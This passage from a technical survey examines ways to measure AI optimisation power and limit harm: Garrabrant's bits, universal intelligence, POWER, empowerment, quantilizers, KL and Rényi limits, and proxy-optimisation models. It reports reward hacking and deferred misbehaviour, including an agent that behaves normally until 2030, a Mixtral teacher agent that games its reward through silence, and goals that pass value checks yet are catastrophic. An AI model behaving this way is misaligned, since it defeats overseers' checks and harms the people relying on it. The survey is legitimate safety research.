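Here *p* is the baseline and *D* is the KL divergence. If the agent disturbed the world more than it had to, the excess does not raise its score. If the agent lowered expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to the baseline level.

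This puts the three-outcome example in the right order. An agent that gets the middle outcome for certain scores 0.14 bits, though the change looks big. That is the number of bits needed to reach the same expected utility by moving a sixth of the probability from the worst outcome to the best and leaving the middle alone. The even gamble scores about −0.02.

With the KL divergence written this way round, an agent that makes its favourite outcome certain gets an infinite score, because it has ruled out other outcomes that the baseline allowed. Swapping the two distributions would give 3 bits for the park, as in Yudkowsky's version. By that measure, the agent that burnt down the town hall to get its park disturbed the world by 13 bits, when 3 would have been enough. The other 10 bits come from the fire, and Garrabrant's rule discards them as wasted motion.

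A measure that gives up linearity also no longer changes in proportion to expected harm. Suppose a system raises the chance of some result from 1/2 to 7/8, which scores 0.60 bits. If a coin flip decides whether anyone switches it on, the chance becomes 11/16 and the score falls to 0.11, less than a fifth of what it was, while any expected harm from the system only halves. Such a score therefore cannot serve as the capability factor in a sum over goals.

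Garrabrant's measure also cannot score a single outcome, because it compares probabilities. An investigator who knows what happened cannot apply the formula without also knowing how probable the agent had made that outcome.

None of the six requirements deals with several acts of optimisation. Shannon had required that the information in two independent events add up, and anyone who wants to total the optimisation power of a thousand agents needs a similar rule. MacDermott and his co-author thought such a rule was the most interesting thing to try next, but they had no plans to continue.

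### Short descriptions and bare orderings

John Wentworth had already connected utility to bits in a different way in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). An efficient code gives short names to common things, which is why Morse code uses a single dot for E and four signals for Q. Suppose you choose a code for states of the world as though houses were common and piles of lumber were rare. Under that code, a builder who turns lumber into a house makes the world shorter to describe. Wentworth showed that every utility function has a matching code, and that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average length of the description under that code.

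The code is based on giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. In the town's case, the park then takes about 1 bit to describe, the school 2 bits and the dump 19. The average length is the sum of two parts, which measure how unpredictable the world is and how far its probabilities are from the code's. An agent can therefore be seen as making the world predictable and bringing its probabilities closer to those in the code.

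The link does not work as a measure of optimisation, though. Every point of utility gained saves exactly one bit, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats the bits as just expected utility renamed. If the town multiplies its utilities by ten, the park's advantage over the school rises from 1 bit to 10, although the town's preferences have not changed. Wentworth had himself pointed out that the scale is arbitrary, and he was looking for better foundations for a theory of agents rather than a way to measure optimisation.

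Some researchers still hope to repeat Shannon's success after these attempts. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress towards its goal. The definition leaves out morality, market price and human preference, so an agent building parks and an agent building dumps can produce equal value.

Altair responded that the search for a measure based on utilities had confused two subjects, optimisation and agency. He argued in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that optimisation is just a system's state moving up an ordering, whereas agents need a utility function because they have to choose between gambles. Suppose five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. If one gamble gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E, an agent choosing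 between them has to decide how much better E is than D. Neither natural selection nor gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their error, ever has to make such choices.

If Altair is right, the 2008 measure's insensitivity to gaps is not a defect. His *Draft*, an unfinished introduction to the subject, avoids calling the ordering a preference, since a boulder rolls into a crater without preferring anything. He still needs baseline probabilities to get a number. An ordering alone can show that a system is climbing it, but *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that you typically need a probability measure or a utility function to tell whether one system is climbing more strongly than another.

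*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, a post written after a 2024 research camp, objected that nearly all interesting environments involve chance. It compares an agent that gets its first or third choice with even odds and an agent that gets its second choice 99% of the time and its fourth choice otherwise. The ordering of outcomes can't determine which agent did better. You can convert the ranks to bits and average them, but then you are back to maximising a numerical reward, which the ordering was meant to avoid.

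The conversion also gives a number that could mislead a regulator. With eight equally likely outcomes, the first agent averages 2.2 bits and the second 2.0. If everything from the third choice down is a disaster, the first agent causes a disaster half the time and the second 1% of the time, but their scores don't change. Altair accepts this for his own purposes. In his *introduction to optimization*, a state can be better or worse than another, but there is "no meaning to how bad a state is". Someone assessing risk needs to know how bad each state is.

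### Scores that name no goal

To use any of these measures, we have to know what the agent wants. Often we don't, and that is when we most want a warning. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that power, in one ordinary sense, is the ability to bring about what you desire. But if we want to use power to predict what an agent will do when we don't know its goals, then how powerful it is should not depend on those goals.

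The best-known score of this sort came from Shane Legg, who would object to Yudkowsky's count of bits the following year, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Goals enter only through a reward signal, which is part of the environment. A chess environment rewards checkmate, and another environment might reward guessing how many heads come up when two coins land. The agent's score is a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

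Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*V* is the total reward, at most 1, that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights because an intelligent agent should try simple explanations first, just as a person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10.

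This measure answers the objection Legg raised in 2008. Printing ten million identical digits no longer scores ten million bits, because it counts as success in only one of infinitely many environments. The measure also needs no baseline. But a computer cannot calculate *K*, and *V* would have to cover infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tries to make the idea usable, describes the original as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

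The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so a change of language that adds 10 bits can cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter thought the choice of language mattered little, since translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice, or more exactly the choice of reference computer, "highly nontrivial".

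The formula looks like the risk sum, but it weights each environment only by its simplicity, not by how likely the system is to have each goal. An environment that rewards dumps is about as simple as one that rewards parks, so skill at either counts as intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives very little weight to skill in a single complicated environment. They calculated that Deep Blue scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because Deep Blue can play chess but is useless in other environments. This is sensible for a measure of general intelligence, but a system that could only design a lethal virus would also get a very low score.

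### Power as a range of options

Turner and colleagues also averaged over goals, but they did so to measure situations. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) they defined POWER, in essence how well the best possible agent could do from a given situation, averaged over the goals it might have. If each use of the town's plot has a random value between 0 and 1, somebody who can choose any of the eight will get 0.89 on average, while somebody who can choose between two will get 0.67.

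POWER increases when an agent gains access to more options, so it captures affordances, which universal intelligence leaves out. However, someone with no choice at all still scores 0.5 on average, and would score higher in a town where every outcome was pleasant. The score also depends on the probability distribution chosen over possible goals, and critics of the power-seeking theorems have focused on that choice.

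Another measure, empowerment, needs no spread of goals. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the number of bits an agent can transmit through its actions into the future state of its own sensors. An agent whose actions do nothing has zero bits of empowerment, and one that can reliably choose among *N* distinguishable states has log₂ *N* bits. This measure handles the coin AI example from Yudkowsky's commenter well, because an AI that could build a Dyson sphere has an enormous number of states to choose from, even though its goal was worth only 1 bit.

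Empowerment can't distinguish a dangerous option from a harmless one. On the town's plot, an agent that can secure any use has 3 bits of empowerment. It has about 2.8 if it can't get a licence for the dump, and the same if it can get the licence but can't build a library. Yet the licence makes the council's agent more dangerous, while the ability to build a library makes no difference, because there was no chance that agent would want one.

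### Four conditions for an adviser's power

A recent proposal includes harm in the calculation again. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studied an AI that can only give advice. People may come to depend on such a system, even though it looks safe because they can ignore it. For example, someone who starts by asking for driving directions may stop checking them and, a year later, be unable to find the route alone. In Oberman's model, the person follows the advice in some fraction of decisions, and the AI's messages can raise that fraction.

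He set four conditions for a measure of power in this setting. It must not rely on assumed probabilities for different goals. It must reflect steering rather than luck, so that a person who happens to live somewhere pleasant does not count as powerful. It must be zero if the advice has no effect, and match the power of an AI acting directly if the person always obeys. Finally, it must allow the person's loss to be calculated by subtracting what they actually attain from what they could have attained at the start.

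Oberman argues that POWER fails the conditions about assumed goals and luck. Empowerment meets those conditions, but it can't supply the loss because it is measured in bits, which have no connection with what the person values. Under another candidate measure, one position is more powerful than another only if it is at least as good for every possible goal. This requires no assumptions, but it often gives no answer, as when comparing a wealthy person who is housebound with a poor one who can travel.

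So he used two measures. The person's power is what they can still guarantee for themselves, whatever the AI tells them. The AI's power is the furthest it can move events from the course they would have taken if the person had acted alone. In his smallest example, the person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and always chooses the hard one when left alone. If 19% of the choices follow the AI's advice, the person can guarantee only 0.81 per round.

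Whether the person loses anything depends on the AI's advice. If the AI always recommends the hard task, the person gets 1 per round and Oberman's index of loss is zero. If it always recommends the easy task, the person loses 0.19 per round. The AI has the same power in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the person's utility function.

Oberman lists several limitations of his definitions. His measure of the AI's power counts the capacity to destroy the same as the capacity to help, which he considers correct for a measure of threat. It also does not reflect how far apart two outcomes are, so shifting a 10% chance from the school to the park counts the same as shifting it from the school to the dump. The baseline, which is what the person would do alone, can change because people lose skills they stop using.

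His approach does put an upper limit on the harm. Suppose the AI can redirect at most 5% of the probability at each step, each step is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. The total at stake is 10, and the person can lose at most 5 by sticking to their own best plan. If each step instead counts for 99% as much as the one before, the total at stake is 100 but the formula's limit is 500, so it rules nothing out. At 5% influence, the guarantee is therefore useful only for a short relationship with the AI.

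## Quantilizers and a limit on harm set by optimisation power

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an agent called a *quantilizer* in her paper *Quantilizers* (2016). It is the clearest case in which a number of bits does limit harm. The limit is easier to calculate than the one in Oberman's later proposal, and it holds for every goal an agent might have.

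### Choosing at random from the top

A quantilizer starts with a baseline of actions that people trust, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and keeps only the top share *q*. It then picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the baseline. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions in the baseline. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, suggests a baseline of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them, which would make the agent a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

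Suppose the baseline for the town's plot is the range of plans consultants might submit to the council, and 1 plan in 8 leads to the park. A quantilizer that ranks the park highest and keeps the top eighth of plans will get the park, which scores 3 bits. In general, keeping the top share *q* guarantees a score of at least log₂(1/*q*) bits on the agent's own ranking.

The limit on harm takes two steps to derive. Throwing out the rest of the baseline makes each surviving action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was, and makes the other actions impossible. Now give every action a cost of zero or more. The expected cost is the sum of each action's probability multiplied by its cost. Since no term in the sum can grow by more than a factor of 1/*q*, the total can't either. With *q* equal to 2^(−*b*):

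expected cost ≤ 2^*b* × expected cost under the baseline

The derivation doesn't use the ranking, so the limit is the same whatever the agent's goal is. It also holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody foresaw.

If 1 in 1,000 of the consultants' plans involves burning down the town hall, the 3-bit quantilizer has at most an 8 in 1,000 chance of choosing such a plan. The earlier agent that burnt down the hall to get its park also scored 3 bits, but it was certain to choose a rare plan, which a 3-bit quantilizer cannot be. The limit therefore comes from how a quantilizer selects its actions, and a score of 3 bits alone does not imply that an agent is subject to it.

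If a catastrophe has a one in a million chance under the baseline, 10 bits of optimisation can raise that chance to at most about one in a thousand. Twenty bits can multiply it by up to 1,048,576, which is enough to make the catastrophe certain, so the guarantee gives no protection.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same limit. As *when to use quantilization* explains, a strategy that makes an action much likelier than the baseline does will have a much higher expected cost if all the hidden cost lies in that action. Protecting against every possible cost therefore requires a cap on how much likelier each action becomes. The best strategy under that cap starts with the top-ranked actions and raises each one's probability as far as allowed until the total reaches one, which is what a quantilizer does.

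This design also deals with a standard objection to agents that aim only for a good enough result. Such an agent might build a maximiser, because a maximiser would certainly deliver that result. A quantilizer draws its actions from the baseline, so it will hardly ever build a maximiser if people hardly ever do.

### Worst-case bits and average bits

A quantilizer's bits set a worst-case limit, since no action can become more than 2^*b* times likelier. Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, commonly limit KL divergence instead. This is the logarithm of how many times likelier each action has become, averaged over the actions the agent now takes. Because the limit applies to an average, an agent can stay within it while making a few actions far more likely.

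To see how much difference this makes, sort all actions into those that cause the catastrophe and those that don't. Merging actions in this way cannot increase the KL divergence, a standard fact that *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) uses to limit the chance of a costly event. If the catastrophe has probability *r* under the baseline and *p* under the agent, a KL budget of *B* bits requires that:

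*p* log₂(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)) ≤ *B*

If *r* is one in a million and *B* is 10 bits, *p* can reach about 0.55. The catastrophe is then about 550,000 times more likely than before, an increase of 19.1 bits. Weighted by its probability of 0.55, this increase adds 10.5 bits to the average. The other actions have become less likely, which brings the total down to 10 bits. The table compares the two limits for the same catastrophe. Its figures were calculated from the inequalities for this report and don't come from any of the papers.

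| Bits | Highest chance under a worst-case limit | Highest chance under a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a million | 0.07 |
| 5 | 32 in a million | 0.29 |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 20 | no protection | no protection |

A KL budget would have to be about 0.009 bits to give the same guarantee as a limit of 10 worst-case bits. These guarantees are upper bounds on the risk, and an agent that gained nothing from the catastrophe would stay well below them. But if a regulator set a limit of "10 bits" without specifying KL or worst-case bits, the permitted risk would be uncertain by a factor of more than 500.

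Best-of-N sampling, a common way of using language models, does have the quantilizer's guarantee. The model produces N answers, and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. A catastrophic answer can be picked only if it is among the N, so the chance of picking one is at most N times the chance that a single answer is catastrophic. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers therefore uses at most 10 worst-case bits.

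The Rényi divergences provide limits between KL divergence and the worst-case limit. They have an adjustable setting that controls how heavily large increases in probability count. At a setting of 1 the measure is KL divergence, and as the setting goes to infinity it becomes the worst-case limit. At a setting of 2, a 10-bit budget would allow the one-in-a-million catastrophe a probability of about 0.03, by a similar calculation.

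*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows why the choice matters in training. A proxy reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of very high values falls off slowly. With such a reward, an agent can increase its expected score without limit, even under a small KL budget, by putting a little probability on outputs with extremely high scores. Kwa and colleagues named this "catastrophic Goodhart" in 2024. The 2026 paper proves that a Rényi limit with a setting above 1 prevents this growth for a broad class of rewards. But this limits only the proxy reward, and an agent with a modest proxy reward can still cause a lot of harm.

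### Which baselines are safe?

Every version of the limit is a multiple of the harm already in the baseline. Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The chosen apple is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected it. They then ask where a trusted heap, or baseline, would come from.

The natural source for a quantilizer's base distribution is a model trained on what people do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of prompting a language model to continue the plan of a good person who wants to accomplish some task. The model might instead continue the plan of somebody who only thinks they are good, which fits the prompt equally well. A commenter on the post was more worried about an unsafe training distribution than about any trade-off caused by the filtering.

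Even a baseline of ordinary human behaviour can contain a lot of hidden harm. MIRI warns in its summary that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose 1 ordinary action in 100 leads through a long chain of events to a disaster, and another 1 in 100 prevents a disaster of the same size. On average, people who act normally cause as many disasters as they prevent. But a quantilizer with 7 bits keeps less than a hundredth of the baseline, and if its goal happens to favour the harmful actions, it could choose only those.

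Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee is useful. He split true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and an implicit part the designer left out. If the implicit part can only be a loss, and that loss averages *k* under the baseline, a quantilizer's average true performance is at least its average written reward minus *k*/*q*.

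In the town's example, suppose the written reward is the eight utilities from 10 down to −8, and each plan may also have hidden costs. If these costs average 0.1 under the baseline, a 3-bit quantilizer gives the best guarantee, 9.2. If they average 1, the 3-bit quantilizer can guarantee only 2, less than the 4 the town would get by copying the baseline. The best choice is then a 1-bit quantilizer, which guarantees 6.5. The right amount of optimisation therefore depends on how much harm is hidden in the baseline, which is inherently hard to measure.

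If the implicit part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee, because the baseline can contain a huge loss that is offset by an equally huge gain. If losses have a known limit but gains don't, either full optimisation or pure imitation gives a better guarantee than anything between them.

Carey tested quantilizers on three small control problems with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel. In another, a car had to get over a hill but earned reward for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. Systems that maximised the reward exploited it in all three, and the quantilizers did better.

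Quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. A quantilizer that copied only the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Of the three tasks, the theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. Carey's networks also learned from samples of the baseline and only approximated a true quantilizer, so the experiments are weak evidence about the guarantee.

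### Repeated choices

The guarantee covers only one choice. Suppose a chemical plant has twenty valves, each open or shut, and exactly one of the roughly one million combinations causes an explosion. A baseline that sets each valve at random has about a one in a million chance of causing it. An agent that quantilizes each valve separately, keeping the top half of the options, uses 1 bit of optimisation per valve. This at most doubles the probability of each choice, but the doublings multiply across the twenty valves and can make the explosion certain.

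If the harm from each valve simply added up, the expected total would at most double. The danger comes from actions that are harmful in combination, and Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One remedy is to quantilize once, treating everything the agent will ever do as a single action, as Carey did in his experiments. But then the 10 bits must cover all the agent's decisions, so an agent that makes a thousand decisions has on average a hundredth of a bit for each.

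The same difficulty arises with many systems. If a thousand 10-bit quantilizers each make one choice independently, and each has the maximum one in a thousand chance of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one causes it is about 64%. If they coordinate, they can raise the probability of a combination of their actions by far more than 10 bits would allow.

### How many bits a useful task needs

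A limit on optimisation is helpful only if the agent can still do something worthwhile within it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a model which just imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Both outcomes are improbable under the baseline, so making the quantilizer strong enough to solve such problems also weakens the protection against a takeover.

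If a useful feat has a 1 in 1,000 chance under the baseline, about 10 bits will make it nearly certain, and the chance of the one-in-a-million catastrophe stays at or below about 1 in 1,000. If the feat has a one in a billion chance, it needs about 30 bits, and the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe rises above 1, so it guarantees nothing. A quantilizer is therefore provably safe only for tasks at which the baseline succeeds much more often than it causes disaster. For harder tasks, the actual risk is the share of successful plans that are also disastrous, which could still be tiny but can't be worked out from the number of bits.

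Taylor's paper also describes "targeted impact", a variant that needs to have low impact only in a restricted domain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* could not identify the source of this variant's advantage over the ordinary version.

Selection also takes a lot of computing power. The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to draw many samples and keep the best, which takes about a thousand samples for 10 bits of optimisation and a million for 20. The post concludes that training a bigger model for longer would probably be a better use of that computing power. One commenter suggested training a second model on the filtered samples to avoid repeating the selection every time, and argued that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimisers, not safer than the model they sample from.

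*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is also sceptical. It accepts the intuition that finding a way to cheat a reward takes more optimisation than doing what the designers wanted. But it rejects a general limit on optimisation because the benefits are unlikely to outweigh the drawbacks, since the limit would restrict all of an agent's planning, good and bad.

### Staying close to an imitation of people

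A different problem arises when the baseline is a prediction of what trusted people would do rather than their actual behaviour. In 2024, developers normally trained a language model to predict human text, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from that baseline model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty would not reliably control an advanced agent.

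Training an imitator ensures that it gives reasonable probability to whatever people do, but not that it gives almost no probability to what people would never do. An agent can therefore stay close to the imitator and still be infinitely far from the people, if both the agent and the imitator have a small chance of doing something that no person would ever do.

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. Suppose it has learned only from data collected before 2030. One hypothesis is that people will continue to behave normally. Another is that they will behave normally until 2030 and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both make the same predictions about data from before 2030, so no amount of that data can favour one over the other.

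The second hypothesis starts with less weight only because its program is longer. If it takes 50 extra bits to describe the date, the reward and the search for the best plan, its weight is about 2^(−50) times that of the first. An agent with a budget of 50 bits can then behave normally until 2030 and pursue its reward without restraint afterwards. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have yet to happen, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it does so extraordinarily slowly.

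Switching from average to worst-case bits would not solve this. In the proof, the imitator gives every part of the reward-seeking plan at least 2^(−50) times the probability that the agent gives it, so a 50-bit quantilizer could adopt the plan too. The problem is in the baseline, which gives the bad behaviour some probability even though the people it imitates never showed it.

Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of this in Mixtral, an openly released language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, and rewarded it when another program rated the student's replies as positive. The whole conversation had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost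 nothing to the KL divergence. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half marks, and the agent could fit many of them into one conversation.

With 10 nats, the agent did the same only part of the time. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real training conversations would have a teacher who kept silent like this, which is roughly the rarity that 10 nats can overcome. A language model judge preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the share of empty messages rose for the 20-nat agent and stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent. They concluded that developers should watch the total divergence, not the divergence per word.

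The experiment supports the claim that an agent can turn a small budget into a lasting change of behaviour when the new behaviour is easy to describe. But the change it produced, a teacher falling silent, is far from a catastrophe, and Mixtral is not the ideal imitator that the theorem assumes. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also left one step of the argument untested. In the theory, the bad plan is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence would be simple whatever the reward was.

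The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. With high probability, the imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person has of taking it, so limiting how far the agent can move from the imitator also limits how far it can move from the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. It would also need people available to answer questions, and it might limit an agent's most capable work.

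*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism in a more practical setting, best-of-N sampling. It lowers the reward of answers that look atypical of the original model, because the scoring program is least reliable on them. This method needs no budget of bits to keep the chosen answers close to the original model, but it works only if the penalty is large for answers that exploit the scoring program and small for answers that are unusual because they are good.

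## What growing optimisation power does to an imperfect goal

A quantilizer's guarantee comes from limiting optimisation power. Three groups of researchers have modelled what happens when that power increases. In each model, an agent pursues an imperfect version of what people value, and the researchers work out how well people do as the agent gets stronger.

### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a human who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The human gives a robot a proxy goal that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

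Their main example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values. Attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the values' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer's proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The system starts from a random or chronological ranking, with plenty of diversity and well-being.

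Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plot of the result shows utility rising at first, levelling off and then falling quickly. To see why, suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, all four can reach 5. Utility is then 20, the highest possible, and the proxy has risen from 2 to 10, so anyone who stopped watching at this point would conclude that the proxy worked. But the proxy can still rise to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. Utility is then also 14.1, lower than at the start.

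Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If diversity were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on revenue, so it would not have settled.

The lowest possible level might still be tolerable. A second theorem gives the condition for a disaster, roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or bad state. When this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually lower utility below any level you name, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

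The reason is that the condition bounds the set of possible states with at least a given utility, say 10, so one state in that set has the highest proxy score. From there, the robot can further lower an attribute the proxy omits and raise one it includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its utility must be below 10. This argument holds for any method of optimisation and any choice of omitted attributes.

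The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns: each extra unit of revenue adds less to utility, or requires giving up more of everything else, than the one before. Without diminishing returns, the harm may never occur. If gaining a unit of revenue always meant losing one unit of well-being, and the two were worth the same, the robot could trade well-being for revenue forever without changing total utility.

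One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered is for the robot to keep every attribute missing from the proxy exactly as it was. Any gain on the proxy would then be a real gain, but the robot would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody had written down.

The other remedy is for the human to change the proxy at regular intervals. This works if the robot never wastes resources, so that whatever it takes from diversity goes into revenue or engagement. The human can then choose a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Optimising it will bring a real improvement for a while, and the human can replace it before the improvement runs out. If the robot might instead wreck diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

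This works only if the robot leaves the human free to change the proxy and does not change the world faster than people can react. The danger therefore depends on the agent's speed as well as its strength, but a measurement in bits leaves out speed. An agent that secures the town's park in a day scores the same 3 bits as one that takes a year.

### An optimiser with adjustable power

Every proxy in this model completely ignores something that people value. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful, and suggests that the answer causes problems for applying decision theory. Neth's everyday examples of proxies include step counts for health and GDP for welfare.

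*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but thought they considered too narrow a range of proxies. A proxy might respond to everything people value and still be simpler than their real preferences. For example, a school ranking might include exam results, attendance and pupils' happiness, but give them the wrong weights.

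One of Cross and colleagues' three models includes proxies that respond to everything. In all three, researchers train an agent, check that its values are close enough to human values, and then deploy it. Each state of the world has a value to humans, *f*, and a value to the agent, *g*. An optimiser with power *k* takes the starting probabilities of the states and returns new ones, subject to a few conditions. At *k* = 0, the probabilities stay the same. As *k* rises, the expected value to the agent never falls. As *k* grows without limit, the probability becomes concentrated on the states the agent values most.

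One example is the Boltzmann optimiser. For a finite set of states with starting probabilities *p*, its formula is:

Ω*ₖ*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) e^(*k g*(*x*)) / Σ *p*(*y*) e^(*k g*(*y*)), summing over every state *y*

This multiplies each state's starting probability by a factor that grows with its value to the agent, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Although *k* represents optimising power, it is not a number of bits. If there are four equally likely states, an agent can score at most 2 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, however large *k* becomes. Doubling *k* also has the same effect as doubling all the agent's values, so *k* means little until somebody fixes a scale for those values. Cross and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1 in their first two models.

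They call the agent's goal *catastrophic* if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as *k* grows, whatever the starting probabilities and optimiser. A goal is partly catastrophic if human value always ends up at or below some higher level. Under these strict definitions, a goal that leads to disaster under only some optimisers doesn't count.

### Two trains and four states

The paper's smallest example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People would like both trains to go straight on. An unnecessary turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash. The agent agrees with people about everything except the crash, which it considers the best outcome of all:

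| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Cross and colleagues don't calculate how human value changes as this agent becomes more powerful. The figures below are an independent calculation from their formula, using the Boltzmann optimiser with all four states equally likely at the start. The last column is for an aligned agent, whose values match the human ones exactly.

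| Power *k* | Expected human value, agent that prefers the crash | Expected human value, aligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

In each row, the two agents have the same power and disagree about only one state. At *k* = 10, that disagreement is enough that the junction works well with one agent, while the trains crash 70% of the time with the other.

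Suppose a check guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a certain share of the states. If people give no state the perfect value of 1, a catastrophic goal can pass any check that allows even one error. One such goal matches the human values except that it gives the worst state a value of 1. The railway has four states, so a check that tolerates errors in a quarter of them is too weak. With 20 switches, there would be more than a million states, and the agent would have to be right about all of them.

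If people consider some states perfect, the agent has to make more mistakes before its goal counts as catastrophic. As long as it correctly gives even one perfect state a value of 1, some optimiser could settle on that state. A catastrophic goal must therefore be wrong about every perfect state and, if human values have at least three levels, about at least one other state. With three or more levels and 100,000 perfect states out of a million, a goal can contain 100,000 mistakes without counting as catastrophic.

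An agent that rates one disaster as highly as the 100,000 perfect states might choose the disaster, even though its goal doesn't meet the strict definition. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such goals can lead to harm, depending on the optimiser.

Counting mistakes may be the wrong test in any case. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives an upper limit on the loss from choosing the option with the highest proxy score. In simplified form, the limit is the proxy's largest overestimate, plus the best true value, minus the highest proxy score. For the railway this is 1.0 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.9, which is exactly what people lose when the trains crash. Adding a million states that the agent values correctly, none of them better than 0.9, would cut its error rate to almost nothing but leave the limit at 0.9. A check on the agent's values therefore needs to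 find the largest overestimate, because the average error can be low even when one overestimate is large.

### A thin spike in a continuous world

The second model has infinitely many states that vary continuously, such as the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The human and agent value functions are both continuous, so similar states have similar values, and both range from 0 to 1. The researchers check the agent's values on randomly sampled states, which guarantees that they rarely differ from human values by more than some small tolerance.

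Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic goal can always pass this check, however strict it is and whatever people value. Their construction starts with the human values and flattens the extremes slightly, so that no state quite reaches 0 or 1. It then adds a thin spike up to 1 at the state people consider worst, and a thin spike down to 0 at another state, because the agent's values must also reach 0 somewhere. If the spikes are thin enough, the random samples will almost never land on them, but a powerful enough optimiser will put nearly all the probability close to the top of the upward spike.

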